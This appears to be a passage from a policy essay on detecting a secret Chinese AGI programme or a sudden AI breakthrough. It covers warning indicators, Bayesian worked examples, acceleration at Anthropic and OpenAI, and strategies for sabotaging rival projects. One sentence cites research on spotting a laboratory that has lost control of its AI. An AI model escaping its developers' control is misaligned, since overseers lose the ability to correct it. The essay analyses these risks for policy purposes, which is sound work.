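| Pooled chips | Several companies lose chips or deliveries at once | Moderate for deliveries, low for who uses the chips | Six months to two years | A shortage, or a shared national cloud |
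| Protected power and sites | A large computing site with its own generators, guards and air defences | High for big new sites, low inside existing ones | About two years | A military data centre with another purpose |
| Reassigned researchers | Specialists from competing companies leave together | Moderate | Six months to two years | A well-funded start-up |
| Tighter secrecy | Silence on one technique across many institutions | High for public rules, low for secret orders | A few months to two years | Trade secrets, or fear of losing staff |
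| Abrupt change in company behaviour | A leading laboratory cancels releases or turns away customers | High | Weeks to a year | A failed model or money trouble |

Grabo would have distrusted the lead-time column. Early lists sorted signs into long-range and short-range, but analysts found the distinction misleading and mostly dropped it. For example, some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been waiting at the border since May. A Chinese programme could similarly gather its researchers a year before its chips arrived, or gather both within a month.

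The most visible signs in the table tend to be the weakest evidence. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) finds a similar problem when looking for public evidence that a laboratory has lost control of its AI. Outsiders can see when a laboratory's hiring, purchases or research depart from its stated plans, but not when it allocates its computing power unusually. An unusual allocation would be some of the best evidence of a crash programme.

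Expensive steps deserve more weight than cheap ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) estimates that putting a big data centre underground could raise a project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars and make a tenfold expansion prohibitively difficult. A state that did so anyway would probably be expecting an attack. But most secret programmes would not bury their data centres, so the absence of a buried one is only weak evidence that there is no secret programme.

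Analysts should also watch for any part of the programme that has to cross a border. In 1962 the Soviet Union moved thousands of troops and missile regiments towards Cuba without a rumour reaching the West from inside the country. American analysts noticed only because the force had to travel by sea. A Chinese programme that relied on smuggled Nvidia chips or foreign data centres would be similarly exposed, but one that used Huawei's chips might not be.

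Several rows depend on people. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) expects intelligence agencies policing an AI agreement to watch for researchers whose behaviour changes sharply and for companies that might be fronts. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds anonymous channels for whistleblowers and sting operations to catch chip owners willing to rent to a secret project. Foreign agencies could offer whistleblowers a secure channel even without an AI agreement. A sting inside China would be far riskier, and a failed one would reveal to Beijing what the agency was looking for.

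An agency could respond to a single sign with a good innocent explanation by only asking collectors a question, such as where the missing engineers now live. It would report two expensive signs to senior officials if they came from different rows of the list and had no shared innocent explanation. It would issue a formal warning only if it had direct evidence of an order, or several signs that only a crash programme explained well. It would lower the alert level if the engineers turned up at a start-up or the chips were serving ordinary customers.

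### Combining the signs

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a rival has a crash programme. Then engineers at several companies leave their jobs and stop publishing, and the government restricts their travel. These three signs have likelihood ratios of 4, 3 and 2, so the departures, for example, are four times as likely if the programme exists as if it doesn't.

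A probability of 5% is the same as odds of 1 to 19. If the signs are independent, meaning that each would be equally likely whether or not the others had appeared, the analyst can multiply the ratios:

new odds = 1/19 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 24/19

That is a probability of 24/(24 + 19), or about 56%.

These signs are probably not independent, though. If a company had hired the engineers for a secret commercial project, it would also have stopped them publishing, and officials might have restricted their travel to keep them from foreign recruiters. Once the analyst knows about the job changes, the silence may be only 1.25 times as likely with a crash programme as without one, and the travel restrictions 1.2 times. The joint ratio is then 4 × 1.25 × 1.2 = 6, which gives odds of 6 to 19, or a probability of about 24%.

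The starting probability matters just as much.

| Starting probability | After three independent signs | After three overlapping signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 6% |
| 5% | 56% | 24% |
| 20% | 86% | 60% |

Two analysts can agree about every piece of evidence and still disagree about whether to warn, because they started with different estimates of how likely a secret programme was. An agency should show officials its starting probability as well as its final one, because the starting probability is often little more than an opinion about the rival's leaders.

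The absence of an expected sign is also evidence against a crash programme. Suppose a programme would have a 60% chance of producing a visible shift of chips within a year, and that such a shift happens in 10% of years without a programme. A year with no visible shift is then 0.44 times (0.4/0.9) as likely if the programme exists as if it doesn't, which lowers a 5% estimate that it exists to about 2%. The absence counts as evidence only if somebody was looking for a shift and would have noticed one.

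Analysts have tried this calculation on past crises. According to Grabo, one retrospective exercise, using the evidence available in mid-November 1950, gave odds of 3 to 1 that China would intervene heavily in Korea, as it did. Another put the odds against Soviet missiles being in Cuba at more than 3 to 1 in mid-September 1962, and at about even by the end of the first week of October, a week before the Americans discovered them. The calculation would have drawn attention to Cuba, but it could not have settled whether the missiles were there. Such exercises also make the method look better than it is, because the people doing them know the outcome and have more time than analysts in a crisis.

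Grabo saw more value in making people examine each report against several hypotheses than in the final percentage. A guarded computing cluster in western China, for example, might belong to an AGI programme, but it might also train military drones or break codes. In 1961, analysts correctly identified East Germany's problem as the flow of refugees to the West, but the available signs led them to expect that it would cut its people off from Berlin. It closed the border inside the city instead.

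### Does China have such a programme?

No public evidence shows that China has a crash programme for AGI, and several facts make one less likely.

Chan (2026) told Congress that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal, and pointed to national plans for putting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices. *China's AI Strategy*, from the Washington think tank AEI, quotes an official account in which Xi Jinping set similar priorities, calling for "deep integration" of AI with industry, along with coordinated computing infrastructure and wider use of data. Local officials and companies are spending money on these plans, so if the government published them as cover for a secret programme, the cover would be elaborate.

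Spending is harder to interpret. Chan reported that Alibaba plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. But a crash programme might not need such sums. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Michael Kuiken of the USCC, the congressional commission on China, estimated that an American crash programme would cost $10 billion to $30 billion over several years. China has a new $138 billion state venture-capital fund, so it could find that much money without greatly changing its published totals.

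The behaviour of Chinese AI companies is more reassuring. If AGI were Beijing's most urgent goal, its best laboratories would probably get Huawei's chips first. According to the leaked transcript, DeepSeek received fewer than the big internet companies. It also took money from outside investors and, like Z.ai and Moonshot, kept publishing its models' weights. None of this rules out a separate state project, or a secret team inside one of these companies.

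China's effort to make its own advanced chips, which Chan called "Manhattan Project-like", is a useful comparison because it has left plenty of public evidence. The latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" against export controls, the state supports toolmakers, and Huawei coordinates the factories. The priority was visible even though the Shenzhen lithography laboratory was secret. If Beijing treated AGI in the same way, outsiders should see that it was a priority even if they never found the laboratory. However, making chips involves hundreds of suppliers, who have to know what to make, while an AI project could use chips that China already has and involve far fewer people.

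CSET's *China's Embodied AI* offers some contrary evidence. It refers to an expert assessment of Chinese scientific papers that supported China's public claim to be working towards AGI. This is good evidence that Chinese scientists are pursuing AGI, but it doesn't show that China has a crash programme. Kuiken went further and said of China, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain." That assumption may be prudent for military planning, but it is worthless as evidence, because somebody who always assumes this would do so whatever China did.

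Translation adds another source of error. The usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general artificial intelligence". After examining hundreds of Chinese documents, Hannas and colleagues concluded that it refers to a broad search for more capable AI, which might or might not match human abilities. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, for example, uses the term in its name. An analyst who read every use of it as a plan to build a machine that can replace human workers would overcount China's AGI programmes.

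CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) calls China's approach a "messy and still-developing mix" in which AGI is becoming a higher priority for officials but does not, and may never, guide the field as it does in Silicon Valley. That is probably the safest reading of the public record. CSET warned in *China's Cognitive AI Research* that the United States and its allies lacked the means to follow Chinese work in enough detail, so outsiders should not be too confident about what is missing.

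Chinese officials also seem more worried about advanced AI than they used to be. Participants in a September 2025 meeting, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), pointed to signs of concern in elite policy circles. This concern is ambiguous evidence, because a leader who thinks AGI could be catastrophic might want international limits on it or might want China to build it first and control it. Analysts would learn more from what officials do next, such as whether they fund safety testing or a guarded computing cluster.

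### What could change Beijing's mind

Grabo suggested asking whether a rival's leaders are committed to a goal, whether force could achieve it, whether they have the means, whether their other options have run out, and whether they can tolerate the risk. Applying these questions to a crash programme instead of force shows why Beijing might reasonably wait. Chinese companies are only months behind the Americans, so the cheaper option of following them still works. China also has fewer chips than the United States, and a secret programme might invite sabotage if the Americans discovered it.

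Some of these answers could change quickly. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, argued that AI research might reach a point where scientists understand the problem well enough to draw up a clear plan for AGI. A huge, concentrated effort could then save a lot of time, but would mostly waste money before that point. If governments believed the point had come, they could suddenly become unwilling to share research and cooperate. So an analyst should also watch for Chinese scientists telling their leaders that they know how to build AGI and lack only resources. Beijing might also change course if American laboratories pulled far ahead or stopped releasing models that Chinese companies could learn from.

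### Mirror-imaging

Mirror-imaging means assuming that a rival thinks as you do. *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a CIA training aid that draws on more than two dozen cases since the start of the Second World War, lists it as a barrier to foreseeing a hostile act.

For AI, mirror-imaging could easily produce a false alarm. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, senior Biden officials became more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release. An official who believes that whoever builds AGI first will dominate the world may assume that Xi believes it too, and see every new Chinese data centre as part of a race.

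The same habit could make analysts miss a real programme. The table above describes what an American laboratory would need, mainly a vast number of chips in one place. But some Chinese scientists don't expect larger language models to lead to AGI. American Affairs describes a school that favours "embodied AI", in which robots and self-driving cars learn from the physical world, and reports that the idea appears in the latest Five-Year Plan. A crash programme of this kind might show up as thousands of robots in state testing centres, which an analyst looking for giant clusters would dismiss as industrial policy. A second list, written with people who read Chinese technical papers, would help analysts recognise such a programme.

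Experts on China can still misjudge it. Grabo recalled that "old China hands" were the most resistant to the idea that China would enter the Korean War. The CIA's training aid also warns against underestimating how committed a rival is. Chan and other specialists are probably right about Chinese priorities today, but an agency should ask them in advance what evidence would change their minds.

### False alarms and the race they could start

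A false alarm could do great harm, because some American strategists already discuss attacking foreign AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes how states might spy on a rival's project, sabotage it and, in dire circumstances, turn to broader hostilities. CNAS recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China developing AGI. In the worked example with overlapping signs, the analyst puts the probability of a crash programme at 24%, so about three in four such alarms would be false. That probability is high enough to justify sending more collectors, but far too low to justify damaging a data centre.

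Demanding near-certainty would also be a mistake, because officials have to weigh the danger as well as the odds. A one-in-four chance that a rival is secretly close to AGI would deserve the president's attention. The CIA's training aid lists fear of raising a false alarm among the reasons analysts fail to warn. Agencies can limit the damage from false alarms by stating the probability, naming the evidence that would lead them to withdraw the warning, and recommending steps that would be worth taking even if the warning proved wrong, such as better security at American laboratories.

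A recent failure to warn makes false alarms more likely. After the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, American officials worried for a long time that it would invade Romania next, though there was almost no sign of troops massing on the border. Analysts who had missed the first invasion were among the most alarmed. The surprise over DeepSeek could have a similar effect. Kuiken cited it when arguing that China was doing better than Americans thought.

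The alarm might start the race. American and British scientists began their atomic work largely because they feared a German bomb, but by the summer of 1942 Germany had decided against a full-scale programme. The secrecy meant to keep their results from Germany alerted Flerov. The scientists' fear was reasonable given what they knew, but it helped produce a race with the Soviet Union.

Something similar could happen with AI. In November 2024 the USCC recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI, although its own chapter on emerging technologies found that the United States led in AI models and total computing power. A publicly announced American programme would be one of the most likely reasons for Beijing to start its own. Kuiken dismissed such worries, saying that an AI arms race was already under way. Several speakers at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting disagreed,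 saying that companies were driving the competition and governments were mostly responding. If they are right, a state programme would make the race more dangerous by bringing in armies and spy agencies and making it harder for either side to stop.

An agency would lower this risk by telling the president about suspicious signs privately. Officials could also ask Beijing about the signs directly. Trump and Xi discussed AI in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. Asking might expose how the Americans had learned something, and Beijing could lie. But China might be able to offer an explanation that American analysts could check, such as the names of a cluster's civilian customers.

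### What a Chinese analyst would see

An analyst in Beijing who applied the same list to the United States would find something in almost every row. A congressional commission has called for a crash programme. American companies are building the world's largest clusters and keep their methods and some of their best models to themselves. Harris and Harris studied how to set up and secure a national superintelligence project. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) lists crises such a project should plan for, including "Chinese AGI" and a nuclear-armed rival threatening to attack. CNAS has advised Washington to prepare to steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

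Some of these documents come from private researchers with no authority over policy, which may not be obvious to readers abroad. Stargate is a private data-centre venture that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025, a week after President Biden signed an executive order on AI infrastructure. An article in China-US Focus, a Hong Kong-based website, calls it the cornerstone of that order. American analysts could just as easily mistake an investment by Alibaba for part of a Chinese government strategy.

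No public evidence shows that the American government has a secret crash programme either. American analysts with the right clearances know whether it has one, so they can test the list on their own country. If there is no American programme, but the public signs would still have persuaded a careful Chinese analyst that there was, then the American analysts' likelihood ratios for China are probably too high.

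## Whether a sudden breakthrough could be seen in time

A warning list works best against a programme that takes years to assemble. A breakthrough in method might need no new buildings or recruits, and the first model to use it could be ready within months. Foreign governments would have to notice the breakthrough, understand it and decide how to respond before it took effect.

### Adding up the delays

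Useful warning is the time left to act after those delays:

useful warning = time from discovery to strategic effect − detection − analysis − decision

Strategic effect is the point at which a discovery changes what a rival can do to other countries, for instance by letting it break into their military networks. In a hypothetical case, an agency takes six months to detect a rival's discovery and two more to work out what it is, and leaders then take two months to decide.

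| Months | Slower case | Faster case |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery to strategic effect | 12 | 4 |
| Detection | 6 | 6 |
| Analysis | 2 | 2 |
| Decision | 2 | 2 |
| Left to respond | 2 | None |

In the slower case, leaders get a usable warning after eight months, which leaves four months before the effect. They spend two of those months deciding, and the remaining two might not be enough to change an export rule, let alone secure a power grid. In the faster case, the effect comes two months before the agency would have detected the discovery, so the agency might first learn of the breakthrough from the damage it does.

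Better spying alone would not be enough in the faster case, because analysis and decision would take all four months even if the agency detected the discovery instantly. The decision is probably the easiest delay to shorten, because leaders can do much of the work beforehand. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, March 2025) urged a Senate subcommittee to have plans ready for a technological surprise that put China ahead.

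Mitre, who directs research on emerging risks at the think tank RAND, also described how the effect could come quickly. A company might announce a model equivalent to a million of the best programmers, and the model might find so many weaknesses in an enemy's networks that its owner could win with the first cyberattack. The owner could copy the model onto chips it already had, without manufacturing anything new. Four months still seems short for most other purposes. An army that used the model to design weapons would have to build and test them, which could take years.

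### Why a method leaves fewer traces

Satellites could follow Huawei's Horinger campus for about two years before each building was fully running. But a training method begins as an idea and some code, and its inventors can often test it on very few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a 2025 study by Barnett, which found that researchers had developed around half of the innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 with less than eight H100e of computing capacity, or about 10²¹ operations in total.

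Eight H100s draw about 8 kilowatts, as much as three or four electric kettles. At 30% of peak speed, they would complete 10²¹ operations in about five days, using roughly a three-thousandth of the GPU-hours DeepSeek reported for V3. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* calls clusters of this size effectively undetectable.

Researchers are easier to track than chips, because perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. But AI systems are taking over more of the research, and they are easier to copy and harder to detect than human researchers. An agency that watches for engineers changing jobs would not notice if a laboratory kept the same staff and gave each of them a hundred AI agents.

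A better method can make up for a shortage of chips. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, analysts measure the combined effect as effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × compute multiplier

The compute multiplier measures how much more a developer gets from the same chips by using better methods. In the next table, a leading country has five times as much training compute as its rival, and the rival finds a method that makes training five times as efficient.

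| Stage | Leader's effective compute | Rival's effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 5 × 1 = 5 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| After the rival's discovery | 5 × 1 = 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| After the leader copies it | 5 × 5 = 25 | 1 × 5 = 5 |

The new method lets the rival catch up only until the leader copies it, after which the rival is as far behind as before. Until then, the rival can train models as good as the leader's, but the leader can still run five times as many copies unless the method also reduces the compute needed to run each copy.

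A fivefold gain would be large but not extraordinary. One estimate that analysts cited after DeepSeek's releases is that better methods normally cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a fivefold gain would be about 14 months of ordinary progress arriving at once. At Amodei's suggested factor of ten, it would be a little over eight months.

How long a breakthrough gives a rival an advantage depends partly on whether the rival reveals it. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI released o1, which gave DeepSeek a public product to study and proof that the approach worked. If a state kept its new model secret, competitors would have neither, although they might still find the method themselves.

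The gain would also make the rival harder to watch, because a training run that once needed 50,000 H100e would need only 10,000, roughly the size at which data centres become easy to distinguish from other buildings.

### Does a big advance need a big cluster?

Warning would be easier if important methods took a lot of compute to find and use, because analysts could then concentrate on the few organisations that have it. Some evidence suggests that they do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer of Google, who say that many ideas work in small experiments and then disappoint in large ones. It also cites a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the benefit of several of the most consequential innovations depends on the scale of training. Someone who found such a method on eight chips would not know how much it helped until they had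 tried it on many more.

These findings are compatible with Barnett's. Barnett counted innovations without ranking them, so the half that needed few chips could be mostly the less important ones. The count also covers only ideas that ended up in two successful models. Developers must have tested many others that failed, and the computing power used in those tests is part of what it took to find the ideas that worked.

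Cotra's simple model of research gives a rough idea of how much a shortage of chips would slow a country down. It assumes that researchers' labour and the compute for their experiments matter equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If the rate of discovery scales with the square root of compute, a rival with the same labour as the leader and a fifth of the compute would make discoveries at about 45% of the leader's rate. If each country's chance of finding the next big method first is proportional to its rate, the rival would have about a 30% chance. The true figure could be much lower or higher, because outsiders do not know how tightly compute limits frontier research.

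Even a method that needs a big cluster may not need a new one. A company can test it on machines it was already using for other work, and satellite images would show the same cooling fans running. DeepSeek probably used only a small fraction of its chips to train V3.

The claim therefore helps analysts choose whom to watch, but it helps much less with timing a warning. A breakthrough would probably come from a well-equipped laboratory they already know about, but they would need a source inside that laboratory to learn that this month's training run was different from last month's.

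### What outsiders could not see at Anthropic

In November 2026, two American companies provided a test of whether a sudden breakthrough could be seen in time. Outsiders know far more about them than about any secret project, because the companies sell their models, publish long reports and employ people who talk to journalists.

The evaluator METR sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on training compute, staffing and test scores, including scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

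| Measurement | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal capabilities index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reported. An analyst with a perfect count of Anthropic's chips would therefore have missed it. METR guessed, with much less confidence, that AI's help with the research caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

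METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic told the evaluators it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress, which are probably what a foreign agency would most want from the document.

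Anthropic's public statements had been less informative. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document added that exceeding a factor of two overall seemed plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. These figures are close to the public one, but the public version left out the uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

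Some outsiders made partial estimates from public information. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied standard economic models to Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–24. Kwa inferred that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though colleagues at METR disagreed. An increase of that size would not imply that progress had doubled. In Cotra's model, doubling researchers' output makes discovery only about 1.4 times as fast, and doubling the pace of overall progress would take a four- to ninefold increase in output at first, and perhaps a tenfold increase by now.

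Epoch's public capabilities index shows Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast from late 2025. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page begun in 2024) that this change was visible without internal data. The rate of improvement of OpenAI's models had risen by a similar amount in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic merely got the same benefit later.

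If so, METR was wrong about the cause, and Anthropic's faster pace is weaker evidence that AI is speeding up research. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule out a one-off jump. The public models alone would fit a single jump with Mythos followed by a return to Anthropic's old pace, but the internal scores kept rising at the faster pace. A one-off jump would put a rival a fixed distance ahead, while a lasting acceleration would put it further ahead every month, and an agency without the internal scores could easily have mistaken one for the other.

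### OpenAI's pretraining record

Developers judge pretraining, in which a model first learns to predict text, by the loss. This is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published this figure for the company's models going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, after that. The public learned of the change nine months after it began.

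Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) ("METR suggests an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures") reports that two capability indices, based on tests of finished models, stayed on trend while the loss departed from its trend. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. A government that tested every OpenAI release carefully could therefore have seen steady progress while one of the main inputs to that progress was speeding up.

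Outsiders had not known about the opposite case either. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's improvement in that time must have come from later stages of training and from reasoning. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed the new figures as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining was still improving.

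The sharp bend in the data may not reflect a sudden breakthrough. OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of its own code and changed how it splits text into tokens during the period, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend is an artefact of measurement. Alternatively, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the bend fits what people already knew: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research paying off together.

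That explanation is plausible, and it suggests that an attentive analyst could have suspected the change in spring, but only suspected it. Executives often say such things about new products, and the revealing remark is much easier to pick out once the graph is public.

Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that laboratories rarely share such data and that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning.

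These cases roughly indicate how long detection could take without a source inside the company. METR's assessment came out thirteen months after Anthropic's faster progress began, and OpenAI's record came out nine months after the bend. A thirteen-month delay would use up all the time in the slower case above, and a nine-month delay would leave three months for analysis and decision. Both companies chose when to disclose, so an agency with a well-placed source could have found out sooner. But a foreign state with a secret project might never disclose anything.

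### The Soviet test of 1949

An agency can fail to warn of a new capability and still detect it quickly, as happened with the first Soviet atomic bomb. The Soviet Union exploded the bomb on 29 August 1949. On 3 September an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. Chemists traced the dust to a nuclear explosion, a panel of scientists agreed, and President Truman announced the explosion on 23 September.

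The new detection system worked extremely well, but American intelligence had forecast the bomb badly. In July the CIA had put the most probable date of a Soviet bomb at mid-1953 and the earliest possible date at mid-1950, so even its earliest date was about ten months too late. It repeated both dates in an estimate of 20 September, three weeks after the explosion.

The detection system could not have corrected the forecast sooner, because it relied on detecting something that happens only once a bomb works. Testing a rival's released AI model has the same limitation, because even a quick and accurate test comes after the rival has the model.

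Although news of the first Soviet atomic bomb came late, Truman still had some time to respond, because the Soviet Union had to make more bombs and be able to deliver them. He could take until the end of January 1950 to order work on a hydrogen bomb. A finished AI model needs no such production period, and it produces no radioactive dust that would reveal it.

### Deterring a project by threatening to sabotage it

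Some strategists hope to prevent a breakthrough, not just notice it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that no great power would let a rival build AI that could dominate everyone else. It would interfere, perhaps by hacking the training run and, if that failed, by attacking the data centre. Knowing this, each side would hold back. The paper calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

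A threat to sabotage a project is a weak deterrent if the project can finish before anyone sees it. Barnett and Scher (2025) make this one of their main objections to relying on mutual sabotage in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at MIRI, which wants an international halt to frontier AI instead. In their view, mutual sabotage keeps the peace only while states can see well into each other's projects and disrupt them. Both conditions probably hold while frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but Barnett and Scher warn that this could change.

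A breakthrough that raised efficiency fivefold would let a project fit into a smaller building. If that building were destroyed, the researchers would still remember the method and could have kept the code elsewhere. They could start again with a fifth of the chips the project would once have needed.

In Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's scheme, states begin with espionage rather than relying on satellites to detect a project early. The insiders and hackers who report on a project can also tamper with it. The three also suggest that AI systems might eventually inspect a project and confirm that it respected agreed limits, without revealing its secrets.

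Espionage is a reasonable way to detect a breakthrough at a company with thousands of employees and ordinary office security, but it is less promising against a small team on a guarded site. Even good access may not show whether a breakthrough has happened. METR's staff were invited into Anthropic, but still wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it. A spy would usually see less and could not ask follow-up questions. Inspection by AI would help only if the rival agreed to it and declared all its projects.

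Barnett and Scher identify another problem with relying on spies. For mutual sabotage to work, laboratories need security strong enough to keep their models from terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments watch and interfere. That balance would be hard to maintain because many precautions stop both groups. It would be even harder to defend in Congress, where members have complained for two years that China steals from American AI companies.

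In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let any country safely disarm a nuclear power, because the defender can use decoys and keep its weapons off computer networks. If he is right, governments have less to fear from a rival's breakthrough and more time to respond. But Karl Mueller of RAND points out that a leader who wrongly expects a disarming attack may still strike first. Poor visibility into a rival's progress makes that mistake more likely, and misreading a graph like OpenAI's might too.

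Mueller also notes that threats of retaliation work badly against sabotage that nobody can attribute. This makes sabotage more tempting, but also harder to use as a deterrent. Large training runs often break down without sabotage, as Meta's did, so a laboratory whose run collapsed might blame its own equipment and carry on, or might blame a foreign power for an ordinary fault.

The contributors disagree about whether a faster race would make such errors less likely. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI in which states guess at each other's progress, so a quicker and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because it encourages developers to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument, as it applies to warning, depends heavily on openness, because a faster race that was no more open would give governments less time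 to respond without making them better at spotting a discovery.

Companies could provide some of that openness. Pachocki proposed that developers use loss to set common limits, which they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan supports working on shared measures. If Chinese companies joined in, each side would learn something about the other's progress without spying. The figures would have to be comparable, though, and developers currently measure loss on different text. A government hiding a project would also leave it out of the reported figures.

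The threat of sabotage is most credible against a huge project that takes years to build, which is also the kind that satellites and trade records are most likely to reveal. If a government needed ten months to detect a small team's new method, understand it and decide how to respond, the team would already have succeeded by the time the government made its threat.

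## Relying on private and open-source analysts

Most of what the public knows about Chinese AI comes from people outside government. Private analysts estimated DeepSeek's chip holdings, measured Huawei's Horinger campus and produced most of the published figures for how far China trails. Government agencies may have better information, but they rarely release it.

Outside analysts may know more than the intelligence agencies about some subjects. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, made this case in *Reimagining U.S. Intelligence for the AI Age*, a January 2025 memo for the incoming president. According to the memo, vendors and independent researchers were ahead of the intelligence community on topics such as Chinese chip production. SCSP wanted officials to build a library of good unclassified work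 by vetted outsiders and include that work in the President's Daily Brief. Its evidence on chips was one 2023 SemiAnalysis article, which can't show what the agencies knew.

### Who they are and who pays them

| Type | What they collect | Who pays | Main readers | How to check their work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research groups (Epoch AI, CSET, RAND) | Customs data, satellite images, Chinese documents | Donors, governments, some private clients | Officials, researchers, journalists | Published data, methods and sources |
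| Newsletters (SemiAnalysis, ChinaTalk) | Industry gossip, supply-chain figures, translated interviews | Subscribers, consulting clients, donors | Investors, chip companies, policy staff | Later company reports and original Chinese texts, but not anonymous sources |
| Testing firms (Artificial Analysis) | Models' scores, prices and speeds | Businesses and AI developers | Companies choosing a model | Repeating the public tests |
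| Commercial intelligence firms (Strider, Recorded Future) | Ownership records, procurement notices, research ties | Companies and governments | Security staff, officials | Linked sources, where the firm provides them |

Epoch AI's *What is Epoch* describes the organisation's tracking of models and hardware as a "full-on open-source intelligence program". Epoch has also written private reports for paying clients, including ARIA, a British research agency. Its *Our Funding* page lists $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, and $2.7 million in March for the public data-centre tracker. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving also paid for CSET's launch in 2019 and supported RAND's work on AI, though RAND gets most of its money from the American government. Sharing a funder may influence which questions all three organisations study,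 though it doesn't mean they make the same errors.

CSET's main advantage is its ability to read Chinese. Huey-Meei Chang, who helped run the CIA's open-source collection of Chinese scientific material before joining CSET, told the Senate that analysts who rely on public statements and a few translations miss insights in Chinese documents.

Testing firms are the fastest of these analysts. Artificial Analysis tries to test leading models within 24 hours of release, according to its *Access the world's leading insights on AI*. It also sells private testing to the companies it ranks, which is a conflict of interest. Its founders told the podcast Latent Space that nobody can pay for better results. Web Directions' *Artificial Analysis*, a summary of the interview, mentions a "mystery shopper" policy of testing as an anonymous customer so that companies can't give the testers special treatment.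 Readers can also compare its rankings with those from CAISI and Epoch.

### Strider's 207 data centres

Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) shows how much an estimate depends on what the analyst counts. Strider searched Chinese sources for Chinese-owned AI computing and supercomputing centres whose plans were public before March 2025. It found 207, of which 106 were operating and 101 had only been announced. Their combined capacity was more than 750 exaflops, about seven times the 105 exaflops of AI computing that Beijing wanted by 2025.

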